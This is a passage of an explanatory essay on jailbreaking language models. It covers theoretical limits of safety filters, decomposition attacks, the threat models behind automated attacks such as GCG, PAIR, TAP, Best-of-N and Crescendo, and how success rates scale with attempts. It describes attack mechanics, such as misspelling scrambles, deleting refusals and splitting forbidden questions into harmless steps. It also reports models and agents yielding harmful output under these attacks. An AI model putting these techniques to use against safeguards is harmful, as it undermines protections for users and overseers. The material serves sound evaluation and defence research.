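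*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) splits the prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, such as "Tell me how to ...", and lets the attacker change only the query. It assumes that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query shifts their probabilities. In place of the pixel rule, it defines an attacker as *ε*-bounded if changing the query can move the model's distribution of answers by a distance of at most *ε*. The attacker wins if the total probability of harmful answers reaches some small threshold *p*, because it can then expect to get one in about 1/*p* tries.

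Su and colleagues prove that such an attacker can find a jailbreak with probability at least

1 − *γ* × (1 − Φ(*a* + *ε*√(*n* − 1))).

Here *n* is the number of possible answers for the concept, and *a* increases with the share of them that are harmful. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. *γ* is how densely training has concentrated models in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with an even spread. When Φ is 0.99, the guarantee is 99% if *γ* is 1 and zero if *γ* is 100.

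Su and colleagues call their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which seems too strong. The theorem assumes that harmful answers remain possible after safety training and that the attacker can find queries that move the distribution by *ε*. Finding those queries is most of what jailbreaking involves. The probability in the theorem is over the models that training might produce, so a tester can't use it to work out how many attempts an attacker would need on a particular model. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not cover multi-turn conversations and that what counts as harmful depends on context.

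The third attempt does use a hardness assumption, but in the attacker's favour. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that read a prompt before the model does and block it if it looks dangerous. Its argument relies on time-lock puzzles, which let a sender seal a message quickly so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, even with many machines working in parallel. A model with enough time can open the message and follow the harmful request inside. A filter that has to finish much sooner can't open it, and can't reliably tell the sealed request from an ordinary prompt, because doing so would break the puzzle.

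The theorem needs several conditions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model could simply replace it.
- There are many different innocent prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. Otherwise it could block everything.
- The filter doesn't have full access to the model's internals when it is in use.

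Under these conditions, at least one model exists that no such filter can protect. Ball and colleagues construct that model for the proof and admit that its behaviour is contrived. The theorem doesn't show that any chatbot on the market behaves this way, or how often a real attacker gets past a real filter. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes well beyond this result. Ball and colleagues defend their example by arguing that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network, through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

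They also prove versions that defeat any polynomial-time filter, but in these the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. A further theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, including filters with more computing time than the model. This theorem is weaker than it sounds because the proof constructs a new definition of harm along with a new model. Villa and colleagues object that the model and the definition then share a hidden channel, and that such a model would already fail their requirement that it behave well when nobody is attacking. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that catches harm people recognise, which is what an ordinary filter has to do.

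### Winning without a harmful answer

All of these treatments locate harm in a single answer. But in the earlier example, where a chatbot refuses to explain magic tricks, a user who wants to know how the sawing-in-half illusion works could ask how small a space a flexible person can fold into, how furniture makers make a deep table look thin, and how stage lighting hides a gap. The chatbot has no reason to refuse any of these questions, and the user can work out the rest.

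Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call someone like this an inferential adversary. They automated the approach with an attacker model that breaks a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, sends them to the target and combines the answers. To measure success, they compare the attacker model's confidence in the correct answer before and after the exchange:

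leakage = *p*(after) × log(*p*(after) / *p*(before)).

The factor in front keeps the leakage small when the gain in confidence is trivial. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 and going from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold increases, but the leakage is a hundred times greater in the first case.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, with Llama Guard 3 filtering both the questions and the answers. With Mistral-7B as the attacker model, average leakage in biology was 0.95 using harmless questions, against 0.43 using a version of PAIR, the jailbreaking loop that rewrites its prompt after each refusal. The harmless questions also raised fewer flags, 0.34 per attack against 1.15. In chemistry, Mistral-7B's difference of 0.48 to 0.32 could easily be chance, though a Llama attacker model did clearly better with harmless questions in both subjects. The experiment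 shows that an attacker can learn what a filter is meant to withhold without a conventional jailbreak. However, answering multiple-choice questions takes far less than making a weapon, and the comparison put PAIR at a disadvantage because it had to get a forbidden question past the filter in nearly complete form.

A test that scores answers one at a time can't detect this, even with a perfect judge. The judge takes one answer and one goal and returns true or false. It correctly marks each answer about furniture and lighting false, so the attack success rate stays at zero however many questions the attacker asks. The tester would have to look at all the answers together and know what the attacker could do before asking. The encryption game already works this way, since it scores the attacker's final guess and not the separate replies.

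Glukhov and colleagues also define a guarantee against such attackers, which caps the expected leakage over *k* queries. A system can meet it by randomly returning blank answers. Suppose the worst possible answer leaks one unit, leaks add up, and the developer wants to allow one unit over 100 queries. The system can then answer only one query in 100, and honest users who ask the same sort of question lose 99% of the benefit.

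Later work has extended the problem from questions to tasks. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), AI agents that often refused a harmful task rarely refused when they were given it as a series of harmless steps, and they failed to complete it mostly because of mistakes. A defender could record each user's requests and judge them together, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points to attackers who spread their requests over accounts that the service can't connect. If honest requests arrive in the same way, stopping more of these attacks means blocking more honest users.

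## What attacker does each automated method simulate?

Researchers who publish automated attacks often say little about who the attacker is, but the algorithm determines what the attacker can see, how often they can try, and what they remember from one attempt to the next. Seven families cover most published methods. One simulates a person who copies prompts from a website, and another simulates a person who has a full copy of the model.

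### Three levels of access

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to the target:

- White-box. The attacker has the model's weights and internal values, and can compute gradients from them.
- Black-box with probabilities. The attacker can send any input and gets back the model's scores for the possible next tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time).
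- Text only. The attacker can send any input but sees only the finished answer.

A service may unintentionally reveal its model's token probabilities. Some services let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, and Verma and colleagues note that attackers can exploit this setting to work out the probabilities. This could matter because attackers in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments needed far fewer queries when they saw the probabilities.

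### Old attacks, gradients and random variation

The simplest attacker sends a list of prompts that worked on earlier models and learns nothing from the answers. Chao and colleagues included such an attacker for comparison, using the ten most successful templates from a public jailbreak site. The templates succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna, 3% on GPT-4 and never on the two Claude models. This attacker needs almost no computation, but only because other people have already found the prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a look-up table of old jailbreaks would be counted as using no computation, and that developers are likely to patch such attacks in newer models.

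*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) simulates an attacker who has the same list of known jailbreaks, doesn't know how well each one works, and learns over many goals which one to use. Trying every jailbreak on every goal would succeed more often, but the paper describes that as unrealistically expensive for an average attacker.

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) requires white-box access. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) add a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and search for the tokens that make the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that has started to comply will usually continue. At each step, the attack uses gradients to find 256 promising replacements for each position in the suffix. It picks 512 single-token replacements at random from these, runs the model on each, and keeps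 the best. Over 500 steps, it runs the model 256,000 times per goal.

PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each refusal, often needs fewer than 20 queries. This figure isn't directly comparable to GCG's 256,000 runs, because those take place on the attacker's own copy of the model, where no provider can see them, while PAIR's queries go to the service under attack. PAIR's figure also leaves out failures. Against GPT-4, it succeeded on only 48% of goals, taking 23.7 queries on average, and used up its limit of 90 queries on each of the rest, for an overall average of about 58 queries per goal.

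Zou and colleagues also used GCG to simulate an outsider. They optimized suffixes across 25 goals on two or four open models at once, then tried them on closed models. This attacker had up to four attempts at each of 388 new goals, using three suffixes and a longer one made by joining them. It succeeded on 86.6% of goals against GPT-3.5, 46.9% against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. "We tested with GCG" could therefore refer to an attacker who has the weights and 256,000 tries, or to one who has only four tries and no access to the weights.

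Best-of-N simulates an attacker who can send many queries but needs no gradients or cleverness. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) scrambled some letters in a harmful request, changed capitals at random and added typing errors, sending up to 10,000 variations until a judge flagged an answer as harmful. Each attempt is independent of the others. The method works mainly because chatbots react unpredictably to small changes in the input, though the randomness in their choice of words also helps. It succeeded on 78% of goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% for a single plain request.

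Resending a successful prompt drew a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so the attacker gets an answer but not a reliable method. Hughes and colleagues also switched off an optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models. They reasoned that someone looking to misuse the models would do the same, which is a more direct explanation of an assumption about the attacker than most papers give.

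### Attackers that revise their attempts

PAIR runs 30 conversations that share no information, and each ends after three attempts, so its attacker resembles 30 people with three tries each more than one person with 90. Chao and colleagues chose this arrangement because successes mostly came on the first or second attempt, and in conversations of more than 50 attempts the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. The attacker model's instructions include examples of approaches that might work. Removing them lowered its success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 76%, so part of the attacker's apparent inventiveness comes from the researchers.

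TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, simulates an attacker who develops several attempts at once and keeps the best. In *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), an attacker model writes four variations of each attempt kept from the previous round. A second model, the evaluator, discards those that have drifted off the goal. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and the ten best attempts go on to the next round. Ten rounds allow up to 340 queries to the target if the evaluator discards nothing. Against GPT-4, TAP averaged 28.8 queries and succeeded on 90% of goals, while PAIR averaged 39.6 and succeeded on 60%.

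TAP simulates an attacker who uses a second model to screen drafts and discards some before sending the rest. Without this step, TAP needed an average of 55.4 queries against GPT-4 Turbo instead of 22.5, and succeeded less often. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen the drafts and Vicuna-13B, a small and less capable open model, to write them.

Crescendo simulates an attacker who starts a conversation with a harmless question about the topic and builds each new message on the target's last reply. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) measured the effect on Llama-2 70b by the likelihood that its reply would begin with agreement. For one request, that likelihood was 36% without preparation and over 99.9% after a single introductory question. The final request almost always worked when it used a pronoun to refer to the target's own text, but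 worked less than 1% of the time when it named the forbidden thing outright.

The automated version uses GPT-4 as the attacker model and makes ten independent runs of up to ten rounds each. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused message and the refusal from the target's history but keeps both in the attacker's notes. Users can do much the same in chat products that let them edit a sent message.

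Russinovich and colleagues allow ten of these deletions per run, so the query budget depends on whether deleted messages count toward the ten rounds. In their pseudocode they do, which makes the maximum 100 queries per goal. If they don't count, the maximum is 200.

Evolutionary search scores a collection of attempts and makes new ones from the better ones. In *ContextualJailbreak*, each attempt is an invented conversation in which the target appears to have already been cooperating. The attacker model receives up to two earlier attempts, with their scores and the judge's reasons, and rewrites them using one of five kinds of framing, such as role-play or troubleshooting. The program favours high-scoring attempts but gives low-scoring ones a small chance of being chosen, so the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early.

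The last family changes the attacker model itself. In reinforcement learning, a program has the model write attempts, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better kinds of attempt more likely. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that this training raised the single-message success rate of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, against GPT-4.1 from about 16% to 72.5% on one set of goals. The trained attacker can then be used on goals that were not in its training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trains specifically for this use, and assumes that a judge for each new goal will be available during the test but not during training. Counting only the queries made during the test would leave out most of this attacker's effort.

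| Family | Access | Target queries per goal | What the attacker learns from | Memory across goals | Attacker's computation | Prior knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of old attacks | Text only | One per stored prompt | Nothing | None, unless it tracks which prompts work | Almost none | Prompts that worked on earlier models |
| Gradient search (GCG) | White-box | 256,000 on its own copy; at most four when attacking a closed model | Gradients and the probability of an agreeing answer | None, or one suffix trained on 25 goals | 1.8 hours on a data-centre chip | How an agreeing answer begins |
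| Random variation (Best-of-N) | Text only | Up to 10,000 | Nothing, except when to stop | None | Random edits and a judge | Three kinds of edit |
| Prompted attacker that revises (PAIR, TAP) | Text only | PAIR: at most 90, often under 20 for a success; TAP: 12 to 116 on average | Earlier attempts, answers and scores | None | An attacker model and a judge; TAP also screens drafts | Persuasion strategies with examples |
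| Conversation (Crescendo) | Text only, with power to delete messages | Up to 100 or 200 over ten runs | Replies, refusals and scores | None | GPT-4 as attacker and as judges | A description of the technique and successful examples |
| Evolutionary search (*ContextualJailbreak*) | Text only, but it writes both sides of a conversation | Up to 100 | Scores from 0 to 5, with reasons | None | An 8-billion-parameter attacker and a 120-billion-parameter judge | Five kinds of framing |
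| Trained by reinforcement learning | Usually text only | Depends on the test; training queries are extra | Scores during training | Yes, in its weights | A training run | Training goals and a scoring rule |

A published ranking of these methods partly reflects their budgets. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack with the settings from its original paper, to reproduce it faithfully, and warns that attacks with such different budgets can't be compared by success rate alone. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for giving every text-only method the same number of calls to the target. That would make comparisons fairer, though it wouldn't account for what an attacker learned in training.

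### The nearest cryptographic attackers

An attacker with a fixed list of prompts resembles the one in a generic chosen-message attack on a signature scheme, who must draw up a list of messages without using the public key. Unlike the designer of a signature scheme, which has to withstand every possible list, a chatbot's developer can prepare for particular lists by downloading the popular ones and training the model to refuse their prompts.

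Running GCG on the attacker's own copy of a model has no counterpart in the usual cryptographic security games, because an attacker who holds all the secrets has already won. An attacker who uses GCG against a closed model is closer to a forger who practises on self-generated keys. This practice is of little use in cryptography, where a new key is independent of the old ones, but language models trained on similar text can share weaknesses. Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models because they developed them on Vicuna, which had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

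Best-of-N simulates an attacker who guesses by brute force. For most goals, 10,000 misspelled requests were enough to succeed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the same number of guesses at a 128-bit key would succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10^35.

PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and evolutionary search all correspond to cryptography's adaptive chosen-message attacker, who chooses each query based on earlier answers. That attacker must forge a signature on a message it never asked the signer to sign, so its queries only help it learn, whereas a jailbreaker can succeed with any query. A jailbreaker can also learn from a near miss, such as an answer that a judge scores three out of five, while a failed forgery against a good signature scheme gives no hint of how close it came. Crescendo can also delete earlier turns from the conversation. Cryptographers treat the equivalent, a reset attack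 that returns a device to an earlier state, as a special threat, but a chatbot user can do it by editing a message.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning is like an attack program prepared in advance. The formal definitions would not count the training against the attacker's limits either, since they ignore the work of inventing a program. But they cover even the best program within those limits, while a training run produces only one program, which may not be the best.

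### One threat model, line by line

*ContextualJailbreak* has an unusually explicit threat model. Its main provisions are these:

1. The attacker can query the target through a public service or on its own machine, and a query can contain several turns labelled by speaker. This lets the attacker write the target's side of the conversation, which a person typing into a chat window can't do. The power is valuable. When the researchers put the same content into a single user message, the share of goals that drew a fully harmful answer fell from 90% to 29% on average.
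2. A query budget *B* limits the attempts per goal. In the experiments it is 100.
3. The goals come from public benchmarks, and the attacker needs no existing jailbreaks to start from.
4. The attacker controls a generator, which writes the attempts, and a judge, which scores the answers from 0 to 5. Both can be open models on its own computer, so the target's provider needn't see any drafts.
5. The attacker sees only text.
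6. It knows nothing about how the developer trained the target, and has no detailed information about its defences.
7. When attacking closed models, it can't adjust its attacks to them. It must replay what worked on an open model, word for word.
8. It wins if a single input draws an answer that the judge scores at 4 or 5. (The paper writes this as "ASR@4", where the 4 is a harm score and not a number of attempts.)

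The sixth provision departs from Kerckhoffs's principle that the attacker knows the design. Nasr and colleagues instead assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, because they want to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. Both choices are reasonable, but a defence that survives the weaker attacker might fall quickly to the stronger one.

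The seventh provision creates another attacker within the same paper. Against open models, the attacker has 100 attempts and learns from each. Against closed models, it replays 40 attacks that had already received the top score on an open model, gpt-oss:120B. Of these, 90% worked on GPT-4o mini, 70% on GPT-5 and 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7. These percentages are shares of proven attacks, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of goals reported for the open models.

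Even this threat model leaves out a lot. It specifies only "role-labeled turns", but the invented conversations typically begin with a system message, where a product's developer puts standing instructions. Someone attacking a finished product usually can't write there.

The budget also leaves out the work of designing the attack. The researchers started with nine kinds of framing and kept the best five after trial runs. They compared combinations on gpt-oss:20B, which was also one of the four targets in the main experiment. None of those queries count towards *B*, so the attacker starts out knowing what tends to work on that model.

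The threat model sets no limit on compute and no error rate for the judge. The main judge was gpt-oss:120B, which was also one of the targets, and the researchers left comparing its verdicts with human ones to future work. A score of 4 means "a competent actor" could follow the instructions with a little more research, but the threat model doesn't specify whether the attacker is competent. It also doesn't specify what happens after a failed attempt.

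### What most methods assume silently

Nearly all these methods share that last omission. The table lists it with other assumptions that researchers seldom state, and shows how each makes the simulated attacker differ from a real one.

| Assumption | Effect on the simulated attacker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts cost nothing | Stronger | A real attacker spends time and money, and may alert the provider |
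| No account is suspended | Stronger | A provider could notice thousands of variations on one harmful request |
| The target forgets earlier attempts | Mostly stronger | Refusals leave no trace, though PAIR also can't build on a partial answer |
| The attacker has a reliable judge | Stronger than a novice | A novice may not know whether an answer is correct |
| The goal is given in advance | Mostly weaker | A real attacker can move to an easier goal |

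The first two assumptions matter most for methods that make many attempts. GCG's attacker can fail 256,000 times on its own computer without anyone knowing, but Best-of-N's attacker sends every failed attempt to the provider it is attacking. A limit on attempts only partly captures the risk of detection, because it counts every attempt equally, even though a provider watching the account would have far more evidence by the hundredth attempt than by the first.

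A target that keeps no memory of earlier refusals is more realistic, since anyone can open a new chat. The provider may still have a record of those refusals, but testers who call a model directly usually test only the model and leave out whatever the provider does with its records.

The judge makes the simulated attacker stronger in one way and weaker in another. It gives a verdict within seconds, even on subjects that a real attacker may know little about, but it also makes mistakes that a person reading the answer might not. In Best-of-N, the run ends if the judge wrongly marks an answer as a success, and the goal counts as a failure when a human reviewer later rejects that answer. A real attacker who got a useless answer would keep trying. Hughes and colleagues blame these errors for success levelling off on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at high numbers of attempts.

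Crescendo's judge sometimes identified an answer as completing the harmful task but still marked it as a failure because such content would violate safety rules. Russinovich and colleagues added a second judge to catch these cases. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes tests that gave an automated Crescendo judge written criteria for success. The judge's verdicts still didn't always match the researchers' definition, so they carried out five of the attacks by hand as a check.

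Testers also choose the target's settings, which can help or hinder the attacker. In the PAIR and TAP experiments, the researchers cut the target's answers off at 150 tokens and, where they could, removed the randomness from its choice of words. Without that randomness, sending the same prompt twice gains almost nothing. A PAIR attacker facing an ordinary chatbot might therefore do better than the published results suggest, by resending its best attempts. Hughes and colleagues left the randomness on in their main tests of Best-of-N, but the method often worked almost as well with it off, because its random edits already vary the input.

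Most benchmarks fix the attacker's goals in advance and average the results across them. This makes the attacker's task harder than in the standard signature game, where forging a signature on any new message counts as a win. A scammer who needs one convincing fraud can similarly drop the requests that the model refuses and keep the one it answers. However, the simulated attacker doesn't have to decide what to ask for, which may be difficult for someone who doesn't know the subject.

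Other attackers want a jailbreak they can reuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of the requests in a field. It considers a careful attacker, who screens each candidate cheaply before testing it in full, and a "blind" one, who runs the full test on every candidate.

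## How much does the number of attempts change the result?

Suppose an attacker has one goal, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each attempt at a goal independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. Testers would almost certainly record that goal as safe after one attempt and as broken after 10,000.

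### Easy goals and hard goals

ASR@N averages this chance over all the goals in a test, and the goals usually differ in difficulty. The table compares two invented tests with the same success rate on the first attempt. Every goal has the same *p* in one test, while the goals in the other are split equally among *p* values of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Attempts per goal | ASR@N, equal goals | ASR@N, mixed goals |
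|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 25% | 19% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |

With mixed goals, the first few attempts achieve the easy ones, and the goals that remain after *N* attempts are mostly those with a *p* below about 1/*N*. Real results look more like the mixed column. In the prompt-injection test of Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was 17.8% on a single attempt. If all the cases had been equally vulnerable, it would have grown to 98% by the 20th attempt, but it was only 78.6% by the 200th.

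Hughes and colleagues, who developed the Best-of-N attack of random misspellings, noticed a regular pattern in this slower growth. The negative logarithm of ASR@N, which is close to the share of goals still unachieved when few remain, fell roughly as a power of *N*. This was puzzling because the formula for one goal predicts a much faster, exponential fall. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined 159 harmful requests individually and found that the fall was exponential for each, as the formula predicts, and followed a power law only when averaged across requests.

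They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if and only if the density of goals near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(*b*−1). A few very hard goals are therefore enough to determine the shape of the curve at large *N*. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its failures fell faster than any power law. The attack broke every goal within its budget, so there were no very hard goals to slow the decline.

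### Forecasting a large test from a small one

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to forecast ASR@N at budgets too large to test. Their method, SABER, assumes that the goals' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

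*p*^(*α*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*β*−1).

The smaller *α* is, the more goals are very hard. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution gives the share of goals that remain after *N* attempts. For large *N* the result is approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − *C* × *N*^(−*α*),

where *C* depends on *α* and *β*.

To estimate *α*, a tester makes *n* attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the values of *α* and *β* that make those counts most likely. This method accounts for chance, which matters because a goal with a *p* of 0.5% would yield no successes in 100 attempts 61% of the time.

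The tester has also measured ASR@n directly. Dividing the formula for *N* attempts by the formula for *n* attempts removes *C* and leaves what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

Suppose ASR@100 is 20% and *α* is 0.3. For 10,000 attempts, *n*/*N* is 0.01, and 0.01^0.3 is about 0.25. The share of goals not yet achieved therefore falls from 80% after 100 attempts to about 20% after 10,000, which gives a forecast of 80% success. At this *α*, every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share not yet achieved. The forecast is fairly sensitive to *α* and would be 68% with an *α* of 0.2 and 87% with 0.4.

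The same formula can be turned round to give the number of attempts needed for a chosen success rate. In this example, reaching 95% takes about a million attempts, but with an *α* of 0.6 it would take only about 10,000. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows faster when *α* is small, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

The researchers tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used three attackers: random misspellings; ADV-LLM, a model that writes adversarial suffixes; and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to devise attacks. Each attacked GPT-4.1-mini and a small Llama model, and two judges scored the answers, giving 12 combinations of attacker, target, and judge. For each combination, the researchers collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000. They then drew 100 of those attempts per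 request, used them to forecast ASR@1000, and repeated this five times.

SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats the observed success rate on each goal as exact, was off by 12.04 points. It does worse because it assigns a success probability of zero to every goal on which the first 100 attempts failed, and so predicts that all later attempts will fail too. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results.)

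The average error slightly overstates SABER's accuracy, because in half of the combinations the true ASR@1000 was above 97%, which left little room for a forecast to be too low. The largest error was 6 points, for misspellings against GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER forecast 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

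The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than random misspellings, but by 15 attempts the misspellings were ahead. After 1,000 attempts, the misspellings had achieved 93% of the goals and ADV-LLM had achieved 75%, according to one of the judges. The fitted *α* was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the misspellings, which means that with ten times as many attempts, ADV-LLM achieves about 31% of its remaining goals and the misspellings achieve about 57% of theirs. ADV-LLM's suffixes seem to work well on some goals and hardly ever on others.

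Slow growth in the success rate protects only against attackers who insist on a particular goal. Feng and colleagues also consider a series of attempts, each at a randomly chosen goal, in which any success counts. Hard goals then no longer keep the success rate low, and the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. With the values fitted for ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, ten attempts at one goal produce at least one success about half the time on average, while ten attempts at random goals do so more than 95% of the time. The second figure is more relevant to a company that wants its service to give no harmful answers at all.

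The Beta distribution implies that attacks eventually succeed on every goal, because no goal has a *p* of exactly zero. If attacks could never succeed on 30% of the goals, ASR@N could not exceed 70%, and the example's forecast of 80% would be impossible. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the formula with a share of unbreakable goals, but a few hundred attempts can't distinguish a goal that can never be broken from one that breaks once in a million attempts. In their statistical checks, nine of the 12 combinations were compatible with a Beta distribution. The other three were borderline or had too many goals with *p* close to 0 or 1.

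Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already fitted Beta distributions in this way to mathematics problems, programming problems and jailbreaks. Earlier work usually fitted a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They also recommend spending most attempts on the goals with the fewest successes, because easy goals provide almost no information about results at large *N*. Adding goals also helps. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 total attempts, about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals gave the most reliable estimate of *α*.

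### Does the exponent stay the same?

SABER's main test extended the results tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000. The worked example above extends them a hundredfold, and Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives reasons to expect trouble there. Biroli's model borrows from the physics of particles escaping from a trap. The language model starts in a "safe" valley and has to cross a barrier to produce a harmful answer, which it does with probability

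*p* = e^(−*a* − *h*/*T*), up to a maximum of 1.

The height *a* depends on the goal, and *h* depends on the random variation of the prompt. *T* is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Across goals, the overall barrier heights follow roughly a bell curve. This leaves fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution would, so the exponent rises slowly as *N* grows, and an attacker makes faster progress than a power law predicts.

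Biroli tested this on two small Qwen models with 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection. He fitted the forecasting model on 100 variations of each request and used it to forecast the result of 10,000. Its forecasts of the share of goals remaining were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.6 and 1.9 for the Beta forecasts. On the larger Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, with no sign of levelling off. A similar rise could also explain why SABER's forecasts were mostly too low. In the worked example, if the true share remaining were half of what the Beta formula gives, ASR@10,000 would be 90% instead of 80%.

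The evidence for Biroli's model also has weaknesses. The fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per goal, three times as many as in the attack it forecast. The main experiments created the variations by adding random noise to the target model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider can't do, though results from a smaller run with misspellings fitted the same form. Nobody has yet made this comparison on a large commercial model.

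Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a different departure from the power law. In their formula, the share of goals remaining is roughly

*C* × *N*^(−*ν*) × e^(−*μN*).

If some goals are almost perfectly safe, *μ* is zero and only the power law remains. If the attack gives even the safest goal some minimum chance of success, *μ* is positive and the exponential factor dominates. With a minimum chance of 1% per attempt, that factor alone divides the share remaining by more than 20,000 after 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues saw the success rate grow in this faster way when they attacked a small Llama model with optimized suffixes, while the success rate against a stronger OpenAI model followed the power law.

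Biroli objects that any finite list of goals will eventually produce an exponential curve, because after enough attempts only the hardest goal on the list still matters. In Biroli's data, the curve became exponential after more attempts when the list was longer, as this explanation predicts. But those experiments used random noise, so they don't show that the explanation holds for optimized suffixes. With a few hundred goals, the two are hard to tell apart. For a tester, this means the far end of the curve may describe one or two requests on the list and not the target in general.

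### What zero successes show

When every attempt fails, there is no success curve to extrapolate, but the failures still set an upper limit on *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose 1,000 independent attempts at one goal all fail. If *p* were 0.3%, the chance of this would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.3%, because a higher *p* would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. For *n* failures, the limit is about 3/*n*.

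Whether 0.3% is reassuring depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Someone with ten attempts would have at most a 3% chance of succeeding. Someone with 10,000 attempts would be almost certain to succeed if *p* were 0.3%, and would still have an even chance if *p* were only 0.007%. At that lower rate, a test of 1,000 attempts would produce no successes 93% of the time.

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with *N* attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester needs to make about 58 × *N* attempts and have them all fail. For an attacker with 10,000 attempts, that means about 584,000 failed attempts on a single goal.

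The limit is even less informative about individual goals if the tester spreads the attempts across them. Ten failures at each of 100 goals also make 1,000 failures, but the 0.3% limit then applies to the average *p* across the goals. One goal could have a *p* of 26%, and all ten attempts at it would still fail 5% of the time. An attacker pursuing that goal would probably succeed within three tries.

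The result also depends on the judge. Llama Guard missed 47% of real jailbreaks in the PAIR experiment. With a judge that misses that many, 1,000 recorded failures imply only that the true *p* is at most about 0.56%.

### Looking for near misses

A developer can learn more from a failed attempt than an outsider can, because the developer can see how likely the target was to give a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly at Anthropic calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer from the target's token probabilities, without waiting for the target to write it. This let them measure probabilities far too small to show up in ordinary sampling.

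Their forecasts cover many different prompts, each with its own *p*, and predict how dangerous the worst one will be. The method takes the ten highest probabilities in a small test and rescales them so that, according to extreme value theory, they should lie on a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest probability among many more prompts.

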